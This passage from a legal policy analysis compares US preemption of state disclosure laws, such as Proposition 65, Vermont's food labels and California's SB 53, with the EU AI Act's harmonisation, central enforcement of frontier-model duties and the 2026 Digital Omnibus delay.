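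The exception protects Proposition 65 only from preemption under the 1990 Act. In 2006 the House voted to override many state food warnings, but the Senate never passed the bill. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide in food violated the First Amendment, because scientists disagree about whether the amounts found in food cause cancer in people. A state that required warnings about speculative AI risks could lose on similar grounds, even if Congress had expressly allowed the warnings.

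An AI law modelled on the 1990 Act would standardise routine facts about models and leave states free to require safety warnings. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does almost the reverse. It takes catastrophic-risk disclosure away from the states and leaves them subjects such as training data and child safety. Its sponsors could reply that a catastrophe would affect the whole country and that federal officials have better access to secret intelligence. But states have long kept the power to warn their residents about dangerous food, even from national companies, so it is not obvious why they should lose control over catastrophic-risk disclosure.

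### Whether a small state can force a federal standard

Vermont's experience is strong evidence that a state disclosure law can lead to a federal standard. Campaigners had sought mandatory labelling for more than a decade, and The National Provisioner (2016) records that their efforts to win a federal standard had failed. Congress then passed one within two weeks after Vermont's law took effect. By then, several of the largest food companies had printed labels and had more to gain from a uniform rule than from further resistance.

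California is a far larger market than Vermont, but Congress has not replaced its disclosure laws Proposition 65, which has lasted 40 years, and SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An AI developer can publish one framework online for every state, whereas a food company had to redesign thousands of packages or keep separate stocks for Vermont. Disclosure laws that are cheap to obey put less pressure on Congress, so Massachusetts's proposal to require evaluations every four months may do more to bring about a federal law than another copy of SB 53 would.

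A federal replacement can also be stronger than the state laws, as the FRONTIER Act would be on stolen model weights and emergency powers. The federal food law ended up weaker than Vermont's partly because Congress left the details to a department that chose lenient ones. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Under Secretary set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

The larger mistake was to preempt Vermont's law before the federal rule existed. If Congress had delayed preemption until companies had to follow that rule, Vermont's labels would have stayed mandatory until then. Food companies would also have had a reason to want the department to finish the rule quickly.

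## The EU AI Act: one rule for all member states

Congress replaced Vermont's food-label law after companies had started to obey it, whereas the European Union passed a common AI law before most of its 27 member states had one. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, says one reason for the law was to prevent separate national laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is mostly a ceiling. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of its main duties in every member state at once, which gives some evidence of what happens when legislators loosen a single rule.

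### Minimum and maximum harmonisation

EU law takes priority over conflicting national law, much as US federal law takes priority over conflicting state law. The type of harmonisation determines how much freedom a member state keeps to set its own rules.

Minimum harmonisation sets a floor that member states may exceed. A 1993 directive of this kind protects consumers from unfair terms in standard contracts, but it doesn't let courts review the fairness of a contract's price or main subject if the wording is plain. Spain let its courts review those terms anyway, and in 2010 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this because it gave Spanish consumers more protection.

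Maximum harmonisation sets a floor and a ceiling at the same level, so states may require neither less nor more. A 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices works this way. Belgium had a general ban on combined offers, in which a customer who buys one product gets another with it. The oil company Total was giving free breakdown cover to drivers who bought fuel. In 2009 the Court ruled that Belgium could not keep its ban, because the directive lists the practices that are always unfair and combined offers are not among them. Belgian courts could still stop a particular offer that misled people.

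### What the AI Act leaves to national governments

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its first recital, in the introductory text explaining the law's purpose, rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A recital isn't binding by itself, but courts would probably take this one seriously because the EU passed most of the Act under Article 114 of its treaty, which lets it replace differing national rules to protect the single market.

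The Act leaves room for national law in several areas:

- **Biometric identification.** Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, and only where national law allows it. States may set stricter limits. The European Commission's *Article 26* shows that they may also do so for identifying people later from recordings.
- **Workers.** States may give workers better protection when employers use AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exception survived the July 2026 amendments.
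- **National security.** The Act does not affect states' powers in this area or cover purely military systems.
- **Laws with other aims.** General labour and child-protection laws still apply, provided that they are not specific to AI.

The exception for biometrics addresses an early criticism of the Act. In 2022, an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that maximum harmonisation might weaken existing national protections against biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation*.

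Outside these areas, the Act prevents member states from adding their own rules even for many systems it barely regulates. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act occupies almost the whole field of AI systems but puts substantive duties on only a fraction of them. On this reading, France could not require yearly audits of dating apps' matching software, even though the Act requires no such audits itself. For such systems the Act comes close to null preemption, although data protection and consumer law still apply.

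### The narrow route through Article 114

Article 114 lets a member state ask to keep or add stricter rules. A state can ask to keep an existing law for reasons such as public security, health or the environment. Denmark has kept tighter limits on nitrites in meat this way.

A state that wants a new law faces a harder test. It must have new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the law must address a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU adopted its rule. In both cases, the state must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which normally has six months to approve or reject the law.

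In 2003, Austria tried to add a rule banning genetically modified crops in the region of Upper Austria. The Commission rejected it, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007 because Austria had not shown that the region had an unusual problem.

A frontier AI law would have even less chance. If Ireland wanted to require yearly audits of frontier developers, it would need evidence about the environment or working conditions, and would have to show a danger specific to Ireland. But a model that helped someone make a pathogen would threaten every member state. California's test for stricter car standards is much easier to meet, because it doesn't require new scientific evidence.

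### What Italy could add

Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025. The law states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. It mostly regulates people and institutions that use AI in Italy. Lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI, employers must tell workers, and judges must make decisions themselves. Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading a deepfake without the victim's consent can go to prison for one to five years. The law also names the national agencies that supervise AI.

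The most legally doubtful rule in Italy's AI law may be the one requiring a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. The AI Act's recitals protect national child-protection laws that are not specific to AI, but this rule is specific to AI. Italy could reply that the rule is really about children's personal data, for which EU law already lets states set an age of consent.

Italy therefore kept a fair amount of freedom over how people use AI, but very little over how companies build it. It would struggle to add audits to the EU's rules, as Illinois did to a law it had largely copied from California.

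### One regulator for frontier models

For general-purpose models, the EU has centralised enforcement as well as the rules. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" developers' duties, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to step in but can't themselves penalise a developer under these provisions.

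The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The main duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely and cause serious harm. Their developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

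The Act describes these duties only broadly, so the EU has a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must find another way to show that it complies.

Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance. The July 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", with no presumption that a company following one has met its duties. OpenAI's request that California treat signatories as compliant would therefore have given the Code more weight in California than it has in Europe.

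| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations; the Commission can add smaller models | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Above $500 million a year |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes and loss of control |
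| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Published, with redactions |
| Outside checks | Evaluation of models, with exceptions | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois only |
| Deadline if loss of control kills someone | Ten days | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and in Illinois's enacted law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation |

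In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold and about 15 more that were above only the EU's lower one. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

The EU is also generally stricter on outside checks, though less so than it may appear. The Code requires outside evaluation, although the Act doesn't, and CSIS notes that a developer can avoid it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if no suitable evaluator is available. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that American proposals are more demanding because European manufacturers can declare their own compliance, but that comparison fits AI in regulated products better than frontier models.

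The American states require developers to publish more than the EU does. A journalist in Paris can learn more from a framework published for California than from one sent confidentially to the AI Office. If California were a member state, it probably could not have passed SB 53, even though the law would have added to the EU's rules. California might argue that the Act's first recital mentions AI systems and not models. That argument would probably fail because the Act also harmonises the rules for putting general-purpose models on the market. The argument would be more plausible for a law about models that a developer never releases, because the Act excludes research and testing before release.

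Central enforcement gives the EU a much stronger regulator than any American state has. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, and the Commission can order it to withdraw a model. The drawback is that nobody else can enforce the duties on models if the Commission chooses not to. In the United States, once all three laws are in force, three attorneys general will be able to take action against a developer.

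MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* reported that several governments opposed giving the AI Office more power at their regulators' expense. The EU still gave the office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. National authorities can ask the office to investigate one of these systems, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

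### One delay in 27 countries

The Act's "high-risk" duties apply to AI used for sensitive purposes, such as credit scoring, and to AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts. Companies must manage risks, check their training data and allow for human oversight. The duties for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026.

Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, took effect. It moved the start for sensitive uses to 2 December 2027, and the start for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The European Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates.

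Even if Spain had its regulators ready and wanted protections for loan applicants to start in August 2026, it could not apply the EU duties early. It might have argued that duties that don't yet apply can't displace a national law, but a separate Spanish regime would have undermined the uniformity the Act was meant to create. Spanish loan applicants must therefore wait 16 months longer for these protections, although they can still rely on data protection and discrimination law.

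A member state can't opt out of a delay to the EU AI Act, even if its government voted against the delay. American states change their AI laws separately. When Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, no other state's law changed.

The same process can also make rules stricter across the EU. The Omnibus banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, and systems for which such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It applies in all 27 countries from 2 December 2026. In the United States, xAI is fighting a similar Minnesota law, and if the state wins, the law would protect people only in Minnesota.

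The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, so it is only indirect evidence of what could happen to them. But legislators could postpone those duties in the same way, and member states would have little power to impose their own in the meantime.

Companies would probably have found 27 separate national laws harder to deal with. The standards were late for everyone, so each parliament would have had to decide whether to wait for them, and some would have chosen different dates. A company selling credit-scoring software across Europe might have had to follow 27 timetables, which a single EU amendment avoided. In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies valued a single framework that put them on equal terms across the EU.

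This is a good reason to make one change instead of 27, but it doesn't show that the change was right. The delay was reasonable because the standards were late, and companies would otherwise have had to guess how to comply. If legislators had delayed only because of lobbying, the single rule would have applied their mistake in every member state just as efficiently.

The EU could also have let willing countries start the same duties on the original date, much as the Clean Air Act lets states choose between the federal car standard and California's. Companies would then have faced two start dates, rather than one or 27, and countries that were ready would not have had to wait for the rest.
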